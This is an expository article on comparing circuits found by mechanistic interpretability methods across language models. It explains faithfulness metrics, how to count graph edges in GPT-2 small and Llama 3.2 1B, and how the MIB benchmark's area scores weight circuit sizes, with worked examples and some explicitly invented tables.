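# Comparing discovered circuits across language models at equal faithfulness rather than equal size

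## What a discovered circuit is and why its size must be chosen

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal steps by which a trained neural network produces its outputs. Much of this research on language models involves finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers traced the early circuits by hand. Today a program usually scores every connection in the model by its importance for the task and keeps the highest-scoring ones, and a researcher has to decide how many to keep.

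The choice of circuit size is a minor nuisance when studying a single model. It matters much more when comparing circuits from two models, usually to learn whether a mechanism found in one is present in the other. This question arises because circuit research has mostly studied small models at the end of pre-training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that most deployed models go through further training or fine-tuning, so a circuit found in one snapshot might not hold for the next. If mechanisms do carry over, researchers can do the laborious work on a small model and still learn about a large one.

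### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The stream begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer then uses attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) to compute updates from the stream and adds them back in. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, while MLPs transform the vector at a single position. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

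Components only add to the stream, so the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses this to draw the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one. An edge is one term in the receiving component's input sum, not a wire or a weight in the network. Cutting an edge means changing that term for one receiving component while all the others still get the original.

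GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied more than any other, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the usual way to count its edges. Each node has an edge to the query, key and value inputs of every later head, to the input of every later MLP, and to the final logits. A head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its values determine what it carries over. Each head in the last layer therefore receives 432 edges, three from each of 144 sources: the token embeddings, 132 earlier heads and 11 earlier MLPs. The whole model has 32,491 edges.

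Some studies count whole attention heads and others count single neurons, so a circuit of 26 units can be large or tiny depending on the unit.

### A task, and a way to switch parts off

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard example, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A simple solution is to list the names so far, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that together do roughly this. Some heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Others carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes a last group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

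Wang and colleagues measure the model's performance by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$.

To find out which parts of the model are needed for the task, researchers ablate them, which means replacing their activations (the numbers a component puts out) with a stand-in, and measure how the logit difference changes. Wang and colleagues found that the crudest stand-in, zero, gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average value of earlier ones and zero is far from that average. They used mean ablation instead, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that have the same structure but contain three unrelated names. Averaging removes the information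 about who did what but preserves the grammar.

Counterfactual ablation goes one step further and takes the stand-in from a specific contrasting sentence. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to some third name, such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. They run the model on the contrasting sentence and store every output. Then they run it on the clean sentence, and each component $v$ receives

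$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\big]$$

where $z_u$ is the output of the earlier component $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its stored output from the contrasting sentence, and $i_e$ is 1 if the edge $e$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every $i_e$ at 1 this is the ordinary model on the clean sentence. With every $i_e$ at 0 it is the model on the contrasting sentence. A circuit lies in between: a few hundred edges carry the clean values, and some thirty thousand carry the others.

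### Faithfulness

If the circuit really does the work, the model should still prefer "Mary" with everything else ablated. Faithfulness puts a number on this. In the form that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopt for their benchmark of interpretability methods, it is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all ablated})}$$

where $m$ is the task score, here the logit difference. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0 and one that matches the full model scores 1.

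Wang and colleagues' figures allow a calculation by hand. The full model scores 3.56 and their circuit falls 0.46 short of that, at 3.10. With everything ablated the model has seen only unrelated names and has no reason to prefer either candidate, so 0 is a reasonable guess for the remaining term (the guess is an assumption, not a measurement). Then

$$f = \frac{3.10 - 0}{3.56 - 0} \approx 0.87,$$

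which agrees with the 87% that they report.

A circuit's faithfulness depends partly on the score of the fully ablated model. Tigges and colleagues build their contrasting sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which reverses the right answer. Suppose the fully ablated model then preferred "John" by the same margin, a score of −3.56. A circuit that still reached 3.10 would have a faithfulness of 6.66 / 7.12, or about 0.94. Its faithfulness is higher than before, although its output is the same, because the ablated score that marks zero on the scale is lower.

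$f$ can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. GPT-2 small contains heads that lower the model's preference for the correct name, so a circuit that leaves them out can score above 1. Scores can also be negative. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested a version of GPT-2 small on the IOI task with only its top-scoring edge intact and obtained −0.97, well below the model's score with everything ablated.

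### From a ranking to a curve

The direct way to score an edge is to ablate it alone and record the change in $m$. This is slow with 32,491 edges and even slower for larger models, so most researchers use a gradient-based estimate such as EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Both methods give each edge a single score, so the output of circuit discovery is a ranking of edges by score.

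A ranking of edges doesn't determine where the circuit ends. The same scores produce different circuits depending on whether the threshold is set at the top 100 edges or the top 1,000. Mueller and colleagues call this threshold a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that the experimenter picks.

Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph whose behaviour is faithful to that of the whole model, but the size of that subgraph depends on how faithful it must be. In Elimadi's ordinary version of GPT-2 small, which had received a further billion tokens of standard training, the circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.73 with 512 edges and 0.87 with 1,000. After that, faithfulness rose much more slowly, to 0.91 with 8,000 edges and 0.98 with 16,000, about half the model. Requiring exact agreement would produce a circuit that includes most of the network, which would defeat the purpose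 of looking for one.

The definition therefore needs a tolerance, and the tolerance is a convention. Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. Tigges and colleagues settled on 80%, only because a threshold this high makes them confident of having caught most of the mechanism. A threshold of 75% or 90% would also have been sensible.

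Discovery therefore produces a curve of faithfulness against the number of edges kept. Hanna and colleagues computed such curves from 30 edges up to 1,000, and up to 2,000 where no smaller circuit was good enough. The curves generally rise, though not at every step. Elimadi's fell from −0.23 at 8 edges to −1.08 at 32 before it began to climb. Elimadi suspects the ranking is the cause, because it orders edges by the absolute size of their effect and so includes harmful edges along with helpful ones.

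### Two slices through a pair of curves

There are two obvious ways to compare two models' curves. A fixed-size comparison keeps the same number of edges in both models, or the same share of each model's edges, and compares how faithful the circuits are. This is a vertical slice through the plot. An equal-faithfulness comparison sets a target such as 85% and compares the sizes of the smallest circuits found in each model that reach it, which is a horizontal slice.

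The following numbers are invented. Models A and B both perform IOI well, and the same discovery method has produced these values of faithfulness:

| Edges kept | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

At a fixed size of 200 edges, A's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.86 and B's has 0.65. B's circuit also reaches 0.86 at 400 edges, so whatever seemed to be absent from it is among the edges ranked 201 to 400, which the 200-edge limit excluded. A researcher who saw only the 200-edge results would naturally conclude that A's mechanism is only partly present in B, and that B lacks, say, one of the groups of heads. They might then spend weeks looking for that group.

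At 85% faithfulness, the circuit for A has 200 edges and the circuit for B has 400, so B needs twice as many edges to do the task about equally well. The table doesn't show that B lacks part of the mechanism, a conclusion that would send a researcher in quite a different direction.

Comparing the models at equal size also gives results that depend heavily on the size chosen. Model A's lead in faithfulness is 0.30 at 100 edges, 0.21 at 200, 0.07 at 400 and 0.02 at 800, so the choice of size can make the models look very different or practically the same. Comparing at equal faithfulness has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since the two models tie at 800 edges if the target is raised to 95%. The choice of target is still arbitrary, but faithfulness means something similar in both models because it is the share of each model's performance that its circuit recovers. A count of 200 edges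 isn't comparable in this way when one model is wider or deeper than the other.

The table is too coarse to support even "twice the size". A passes 85% at more than 100 edges and at most 200, and B at more than 200 and at most 400, so the true ratio could be anywhere between 1 and 4. Elimadi also treats measured crossings as intervals. Tigges and colleagues avoid most of the problem by running a binary search over circuit sizes instead of testing a few fixed ones.

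Recent studies compare circuits either at a fixed size or at a fixed level of faithfulness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tabulates faithfulness at 5% of a model's edges, and also plots how it changes with size. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias and factual gender in models of seven and eight billion parameters, looks for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80% of performance, adding edges ten thousand at a time. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, set the threshold at 85% for each of four models. Mueller and colleagues instead average faithfulness across circuit sizes.

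Comparing circuits at equal faithfulness can help show whether a mechanism in one model is present in another. Tigges and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open models that share their training data and differ in size. In each model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they took the smallest circuit that reached 80% faithfulness. For IOI, the number of components in the circuit rose with the size of the model (a correlation of 0.72). If they had instead used the circuit size that suited the smallest model for every model, the larger models' circuits would probably have been less faithful, and this could have been mistaken for a difference in mechanism.

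The circuits' sizes could not show that the mechanism was the same, so the researchers had to test what individual heads do. They did this in the models from 160 million parameters up, since the smallest never learns the task. All of these models had working name movers and heads that turn the name movers away from the repeated name. The heads that detect a repeated name directly were missing from the 160-million-parameter model's circuit but present in others. A faithfulness score would not have revealed this difference, and even within one model, different circuits can score about the same. Wang and colleagues built a second, smaller IOI circuit for GPT-2 small that was about as faithful as the full one, although it lacked the heads that write against the answer and the backups that take over when the name movers fail.

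## What 1,000 edges mean in GPT-2 small and in Llama 3.2 1B

A thousand edges make up a much larger share of GPT-2 small than of Llama 3.2 1B, whose graph has about twelve times as many edges. For an ordinary transformer, the total number of edges depends only on the number of layers and the number of heads in each. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, has 16 layers of 32 heads.

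### Counting the edges

The formula below comes from counting edges directly, not from a published source, and two published totals are used to check it. It applies to a model with $L$ layers, each with $H$ heads and one MLP. It follows the usual rule for GPT-2 small, which counts edges to a head's query, key and value inputs separately.

Before layer $\ell$ come the token embeddings and the $H+1$ components of each earlier layer, which makes $1 + (\ell-1)(H+1)$ sources. Each source sends three edges to every head in layer $\ell$ and one to its MLP, so $3H+1$ in all. Summing the sources over the layers gives

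$$S = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big[1 + (\ell-1)(H+1)\big] = L + \frac{(H+1)\,L(L-1)}{2}$$

and therefore $(3H+1)S$ edges. This leaves out two groups. An MLP normally runs after the heads of its own layer and receives an edge from each, which adds $HL$. The logits receive one edge from every component and one from the embeddings, which adds $(H+1)L + 1$. The total is

$$E = (3H+1)\,S + (2H+1)\,L + 1.$$

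For GPT-2 small, $S = 12 + 13 \cdot 66 = 870$ and $E = 37 \cdot 870 + 25 \cdot 12 + 1 = 32{,}491$, the total Hanna and colleagues give. For Llama 3.2 1B, $S = 16 + 33 \cdot 120 = 3{,}976$ and $E = 97 \cdot 3{,}976 + 65 \cdot 16 + 1 = 386{,}713$. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on finding the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt, gives the same total.

The first term dominates, so $E$ is roughly $1.5\,(HL)^2$. $HL$, the number of heads in the whole model, is 144 in GPT-2 small and 512 in Llama 3.2 1B. Llama therefore has about 3.6 times as many heads and nearly 12 times as many edges, with only a little more than three times as many nodes.

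| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes, with embeddings and logits | 158 | 530 |
| Possible edges | 32,491 | 386,713 |
| 1,000 edges as a share | 3.1% | 0.26% |
| 5% of edges as a count | 1,625 | 19,336 |

An edge budget that suits one model can be badly wrong for another. The 1–2% of edges that Hanna and colleagues aimed for is 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small and 3,867 to 7,734 in Llama 3.2 1B. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the shape of Llama 3 8B, has 1,592,881 edges by the formula, so *GKnow*'s step of 10,000 edges is 0.6% of the total. The same step would be almost a third of the edges in GPT-2 small.

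Even within one model, a budget of 1,000 edges can produce a smaller circuit. After selecting edges, Hanna and colleagues prune every component with no incoming or no outgoing edge left, since it can't pass anything from the input to the output. On subject–verb agreement, a budget of 1,000 left 916 edges with EAP-IG but only 807 with EAP, the simpler method that takes the gradient at a single point. Pruning removed EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges entirely. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which is essential for this task but counts the same as any other edge.

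### Equal counts and equal shares

Suppose GPT-2 small does a task with a circuit of 1,000 edges, and a second model does it the same way, except that each original head is split into two heads of half the width. The second model has 12 layers of 24 heads and about as many parameters as the first, but its graph has 121,915 edges, 3.75 times as many. Each edge between two heads has become four, because there are now two senders and two receivers. If the circuit runs mostly between heads, the second model needs close to 4,000 edges for the same task. Limiting both circuits to 1,000 edges would cut off most of the second one and make the mechanism look weak or incomplete, whereas keeping 3.1% of each model's edges would give a roughly fair comparison.

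Suppose instead that the second model has 24 layers of 12 heads, and that the extra 12 layers do nothing for this task. The original edges still exist, since every component has a direct edge to every later one, however many layers lie between them. The circuit still has 1,000 edges, but the graph now has 134,245. It is therefore fair to compare the models at an equal number of edges, but not at an equal share. Keeping 5% of the edges would mean 1,625 in the first model and 6,712 in the second, which is thousands more than the second model needs. If a task took 2,000 edges in both models, a 5% circuit would be too small in the first and more than large enough in the second.

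Comparing circuits with the same number of edges is fair if the larger model's extra parts play no role in the task. If the larger model instead divides the same work among more parts, the fair comparison is between circuits that contain the same share of each model's edges. Nobody knows in advance which of these describes a given pair of models. Llama 3.2 1B has more layers than GPT-2 small and more heads per layer, and it probably both adds parts that play no role in the task and divides the work more finely.

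Comparing circuits at equal faithfulness removes the need to pick a size beforehand, but the resulting sizes are still measured in edges. In the split-head example, both models reach the target faithfulness with the same mechanism, yet one circuit has almost four times as many edges as the other. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size rises with model size in Pythia, which is compatible with an unchanged mechanism. Reporting both the number of edges and their share of the model's total would at least show whether the conclusion depends on which measure is used.

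It is hard to tell from measured circuits which yardstick is better, because the number of edges needed also depends on the task and on how well the edges are ranked. Wu and Barez found that 1,000 edges recover roughly 65% of GPT-2 small's performance on IOI when one circuit has to serve the whole dataset. With a separate circuit for each sentence, 1,000 edges recovered less than half of the performance on average. They also tested Llama 3.2 1B on astronomy questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. There, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, 25.9% of the graph, before its circuits did better than randomly chosen edges.

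This is not good evidence of a hundredfold difference between the models, because exam questions are harder than IOI and the edges were ranked poorly. EAP-IG sometimes failed on a prompt but found a good circuit for it when run on a paraphrase. Wu and Barez therefore used a search that tries several candidate circuits and keeps the best. With this search, 1.3% of the edges, about 5,000, recovered on average around 60% of the model's behaviour on an MMLU question. Their measure of faithfulness penalises overshooting the full model as much as falling short of it. They conclude that the method was more responsible for the enormous circuits than the questions were. A method that ranks edges worse in one model than in the other can therefore create a difference in circuit size by itself.

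### What an edge can carry

The formula for the number of edges doesn't include the width of the residual stream, which is 768 in GPT-2 small and 2,048 in Llama 3.2 1B. Doubling the width without changing the number of layers or heads would add no edges, but each edge would carry a longer vector. The difference matters most for MLPs, which have 3,072 hidden units per layer in GPT-2 small and 8,192 in Llama 3.2 1B. An edge from an MLP counts as one edge in both models, although it combines the output of more than twice as many units in Llama 3.2 1B.

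Llama 3.2 1B also has a design that makes its edge count partly a matter of bookkeeping. Its 32 heads per layer compute their own queries, but every four heads share one set of keys and values, so a layer has only 8 sets. The published total of 386,713 fits only if each head has its own key and value inputs, as if the heads shared nothing. Counting each shared input once gives 48 attention inputs per layer where the usual rule gives 96, and the formula becomes

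$$49 \cdot 3{,}976 + 65 \cdot 16 + 1 = 195{,}865.$$

This is about half the published figure for the same network, so a thousand edges would be 0.51% of the graph instead of 0.26%. But the usual count allows a finer intervention, in which an experimenter ablates the key input for one head and leaves it intact for the other three. This isn't possible in the unmodified model, because it computes the shared key only once.

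In some models, Pythia among them, the MLP runs in parallel with the attention heads of its layer, and both read the stream as it stood before the layer began. The MLP then receives nothing from those heads, $HL$ edges disappear, and the total is

$$E_{\text{parallel}} = (3H+1)\,S + (H+1)\,L + 1.$$

A parallel model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 32,347 edges, only 144 fewer than GPT-2 small, but the difference may still affect a circuit. If a mechanism in GPT-2 small passes from a head to the MLP of the same layer, the same mechanism in a parallel model can't reach an MLP until the next layer. The two circuits then can't match edge for edge, even if they perform the same steps.

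### Nodes and neurons

Some methods score whole components, or single neurons, and then there are no individual edges to count. Mueller and colleagues needed a common unit for their benchmark and treat including a node as equivalent to including all of its outgoing edges. If only some of the node's neurons are in the circuit, each of those edges counts in proportion. Their weighted edge count is

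$$|\mathcal{C}| = \sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}} \frac{|N_u \cap N_{\mathcal{C}}|}{|N_u|}$$

where $N_u$ is the set of neurons in component $u$ and $N_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. "Neuron" here means one dimension of the vector that a component puts out, so a component of GPT-2 small typically has 768. A circuit that keeps whole components has a fraction of 1 for every edge, and the formula reduces to an ordinary count.

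Under this rule, the number of edges counted for a head depends heavily on its layer. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has one edge to the MLP in its own layer, 37 to each of the 11 later layers and one to the logits, for a total of 409. A head in the last layer has two. The average over all 144 heads is 205.5. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, and that many heads spread evenly over the layers would count as about 5,300 edges, or 16% of the graph.

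Mueller and colleagues ran into this problem with their smallest circuits, which may contain at most 0.1% of the edges, or 32 in GPT-2 small. A single early head has more than twelve times that many. They therefore score nodes neuron by neuron, so one neuron of a first-layer head counts as 409/768 of an edge, or about half. Node-level circuits still did poorly in their tests, and they suspect this is because each node includes so many edges, some of which the task doesn't need.

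The weighted count makes different kinds of circuit comparable within one model if a tenth of a component's neurons can be treated as equivalent to a tenth of its edges. This isn't guaranteed, since a few dimensions may carry most of what the task needs. The count is less useful for comparing models. Mueller and colleagues divide it by the number of possible edges, which gives a share of the model's edges, so comparisons between models are fair only if equal shares are a fair standard. Work on sparse transformers uses an even finer unit, counting single weights as edges.

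### Edges at each token position

All the totals so far count each edge once for the whole prompt. If the edge from a head to a later MLP is in the circuit, it stays intact at every token, even if the task needs it at only one. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) splits each edge by token position and adds edges that run within a head from earlier positions to later ones. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the resulting graph has about 593,000 edges on average, some 18 times the usual 32,491 for the same model.

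The comparison between position-aware and ordinary circuits used a task in which GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first. The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Faithfulness here was the circuit's score divided by the full model's, without subtracting the score of the ablated model. Part of the reduction comes from what counts as an edge, because a position-aware circuit can keep an edge at the one token where it matters and ablate it everywhere else.

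The ranking changes too, because an edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can end up with a total score near zero, and an edge with a small effect at many positions can overtake one with a large effect at a single position. To measure the effect of cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges for IOI once with it and once without it. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method from different subsets of the data.

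With position-aware edges, the size of the graph depends on the prompt as well as the model. Llama 3 8B has an average of 25.7 million edges on IOI and 33.8 million on one version of WinoBias, a test of gender bias with longer prompts. Keeping 5% of the edges would leave about 1.3 million on IOI and 1.7 million on WinoBias. Prompts within a dataset can also differ in length, so Haklay and colleagues group tokens into spans with the same role, such as the subject of the sentence, and choose edges between spans. Each chosen edge then represents more token-level edges in prompts with longer spans, and the circuit size they report is an average over the examples.

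## Averaging over all sizes in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare circuit discovery methods on a common set of models and tasks. It measures the faithfulness of each method's circuits at a range of sizes and averages the results. One method may find the better circuit at 100 edges and another at 1,000, so choosing a single size would partly decide which method wins.

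Averaging over all circuit sizes lets us compare models without choosing a fixed size or a faithfulness target. But the average in MIB gives most of its weight to circuits far larger than anyone would want to study.

### The two integrals

Let $\mathcal{C}_k$ be the circuit that a method finds when it may keep at most a share $k$ of the model's edges, and let $f$ be faithfulness. The two scores are

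$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, so a perfect score is 0.

Exact integrals would require infinitely many circuits. Mueller and colleagues use ten shares between 0.001 and 1, with the same 1, 2, 5 pattern in each factor of ten (0.001, 0.002 and 0.005, then 0.01 and so on). They then apply the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the strips underneath. The strip between shares $k_i$ and $k_{i+1}$ contributes

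$$\frac{f(\mathcal{C}_{k_i}) + f(\mathcal{C}_{k_{i+1}})}{2}\,(k_{i+1} - k_i)$$

to CPR, and CMD uses $|1-f|$ in place of $f$. The last of the ten points comes for free, since a circuit with every edge is the model itself and has a faithfulness of 1. Anyone who enters a method supplies either nine circuits or a set of scores from which the benchmark builds them.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits made of randomly ranked edges get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. A curve that stays at 0 up to half the edges and is 1 for the full model would get the same values after rounding, because the rule joins those two points with a straight line and the area under that line is 0.25. The benchmark takes no measurements between half the edges and the full model, so the curve there is an assumption.

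### Signed and absolute rankings

Some researchers look for the components that help a model do a task, while others look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its failures. Mueller and colleagues consider both aims valid, but point out that some studies search for one kind of circuit and then evaluate it as the other. They intend CPR for the first aim and CMD for the second.

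The two scores also use different rankings of the edges. EAP scores the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the contrasting input, and the derivative is the slope of the task score $m$ with respect to the input of $v$. EAP-IG replaces the single slope with an average over several steps between the two inputs. The score is positive if the clean value on that edge raises the task score, and negative if it lowers it.

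The benchmark ranks edges by their signed scores when computing CPR, so harmful edges come last. For CMD it ranks them by absolute value, so a strongly harmful edge enters the circuit as early as a strongly helpful one.

Signed ranking can raise faithfulness far above 1 because it leaves out harmful components, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit, until the circuit is large. Faithfulness then falls to 1 as these components are added back and the circuit approaches the full model. EAP-IG gets a CPR of 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2 small. The full model's point accounts for 0.25 of this, so the other nine circuits must have a weighted average faithfulness of about 2.1. In Gemma-2 2B, where the CPR is 3.20, the same calculation gives nearly 4.

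The CMD score comes from a different series of circuits, built from the same edge scores. If the area under a curve is 1.85, the area between the curve and 1 must be at least 0.85, but the reported CMD for the same method, model and task is 0.03. CPR is a poor guide for comparing circuits at equal faithfulness, because above 1 a higher value means that the circuit resembles the model less.

### Models, tasks and results

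Mueller and colleagues tested four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Besides IOI, the tasks are addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (MCQA), and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has grade-school science questions split into an easy and a challenge part. Each MCQA prompt contains the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the task isolates the ability to handle the multiple-choice format.

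A circuit would mean little if the model couldn't do the task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark covers only model-task combinations where the model gets at least 75% of answers right. GPT-2 small gets 6% on MCQA, so it appears only under IOI. The benchmark excludes Qwen and Gemma from arithmetic because they split numbers into single digits. Eleven combinations remain, and only IOI includes all four models.

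The table gives the main results. "EAP-IG" is the version that takes its steps between the input embeddings. The learned mask is uniform gradient sampling, which trains a number for every edge so that the model keeps its behaviour with as few edges as possible. This method needed too much memory for the larger models.

| Task and model | Random, CMD | EAP, CMD | EAP-IG, CMD | Learned mask, CMD | EAP-IG, CPR |
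|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – | 3.20 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | 0.99 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.06 | – | 1.64 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | – | 1.05 |
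| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | 1.53 |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | – | 1.04 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | – | 0.98 |

EAP-IG does best on average, and every method in the table is far better than chance. Its lead over plain EAP is small on CMD, where EAP is ahead in three of the eleven rows, and much larger on CPR. The learned mask got a CPR of only 0.97 on IOI in GPT-2 small, which is unsurprising because it is trained to match the model rather than exceed it.

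Exact patching, which ablates each edge in turn and records the effect that EAP approximates, does not always rank edges well. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the Qwen result may be poor because they used fewer examples, as the method is very slow. They also point to a deeper limitation, which is that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of ablating thousands of edges at once.

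The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also tests the methods against a known answer, using a small transformer with 6 layers and 4 heads per layer that was trained to implement a given IOI circuit. EAP-IG ranked an edge of the true circuit above an edge outside it 71% of the time. Information flow routes, a method that ranks edges by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, did equally well. Yet on IOI in Llama-3.1, information flow routes had a CMD of 0.83, worse than random edges. A method can evidently match EAP-IG at recovering a planted circuit and still do very badly on the area scores in a real model.

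### Large circuits carry most of the weight

The trapezoidal rule weights each of the ten points by half the combined width of the strips beside it. The strips are narrow for small circuits and very wide for large ones, so about 80% of the area lies above a 0.2 share of the edges and about 1% lies below 0.01. In GPT-2 small, circuits of more than 6,500 edges mostly determine the score, and circuits of up to 325 edges have almost no influence on it. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1–2% of a model's edges, a range that falls in a strip with 1% of the area.

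Two invented curves show what this does to a comparison.

| Share of edges | Weight | Faithfulness of A | Faithfulness of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
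| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

A reaches 85% faithfulness with 1% of the edges, and B needs 10%. At 1% of the edges, B recovers only a fifth of its model's performance. Multiplying each curve's distance from 1 by the weights and adding up gives

$$\text{CMD}_A \approx 0.007, \qquad \text{CMD}_B \approx 0.052.$$

Both look excellent on a scale where random edges score about 0.75. The CPR scores are even closer in relative terms, at 0.99 and 0.95. A leaderboard reader would be unlikely to guess from these scores that one circuit is ten times the size of the other.

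The ratio of the two CMD scores, about 8, is much more informative than their difference. There is a reason for this. If a curve rises steadily from 0 to 1, one can cut the area above it into horizontal slices instead of vertical ones. The slice at a faithfulness of $t$ is as long as the share of edges $k(t)$ needed to reach $t$, so

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 k(t)\,dt.$$

CMD is then the average size at target over all targets from 0 to 1. On average, A needs about 0.7% of the edges and B needs about 5%. So for well-behaved curves, the benchmark's score is closely related to an equal-faithfulness comparison.

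The average includes faithfulness targets nobody would choose, and the highest targets count most because they need the most edges. Raising faithfulness the last part of the way to 1 can take many times more edges than everything before it, as in Elimadi's standard GPT-2 small, and CMD is very sensitive to this last part. If A's faithfulness at half the edges were 0.95 instead of 1, its CMD would increase by 0.02, which is three times the original total, but its size at 85% faithfulness would not change.

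Overshooting full faithfulness can also make CMD favor B. If A's faithfulness were 1.15 at half the edges, its CMD would rise to 0.067 and B would score better, although A would still reach 85% faithfulness with a tenth of the share of edges that B needs. In Elimadi's measurements of two versions of GPT-2 small, area and size at target also disagree.

Plotting size on a logarithmic axis would give equal weight to each of the three factors of ten between 0.001 and 1. Circuits below 1% of the edges would count for a third of the score instead of a hundredth, and those above 20% for less than a quarter. The average distance from 1 would then be 0.17 for A and 0.48 for B. The gap of 0.31 is close to a third of the axis, which is how far a curve shifts when its circuits need ten times as many edges. A's hypothetical overshoot would raise its distance only to 0.19, so A would stay well ahead.

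A logarithmic axis, however, has no natural starting point because it never reaches zero, and starting it at 0.001 rather than 0.0001 changes every score. It would also give much more influence to tiny circuits, whose faithfulness can be erratic. The smallest MIB circuit in GPT-2 small has 32 edges, the size at which Elimadi measured a faithfulness of −1.08.

### Do harmful components deserve a penalty?

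Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object that CMD penalises a method for correctly identifying harmful edges. If a method finds that an edge strongly harms performance, the absolute ranking puts that edge into the circuit early. This lowers faithfulness and makes CMD worse than if the method had missed the edge.

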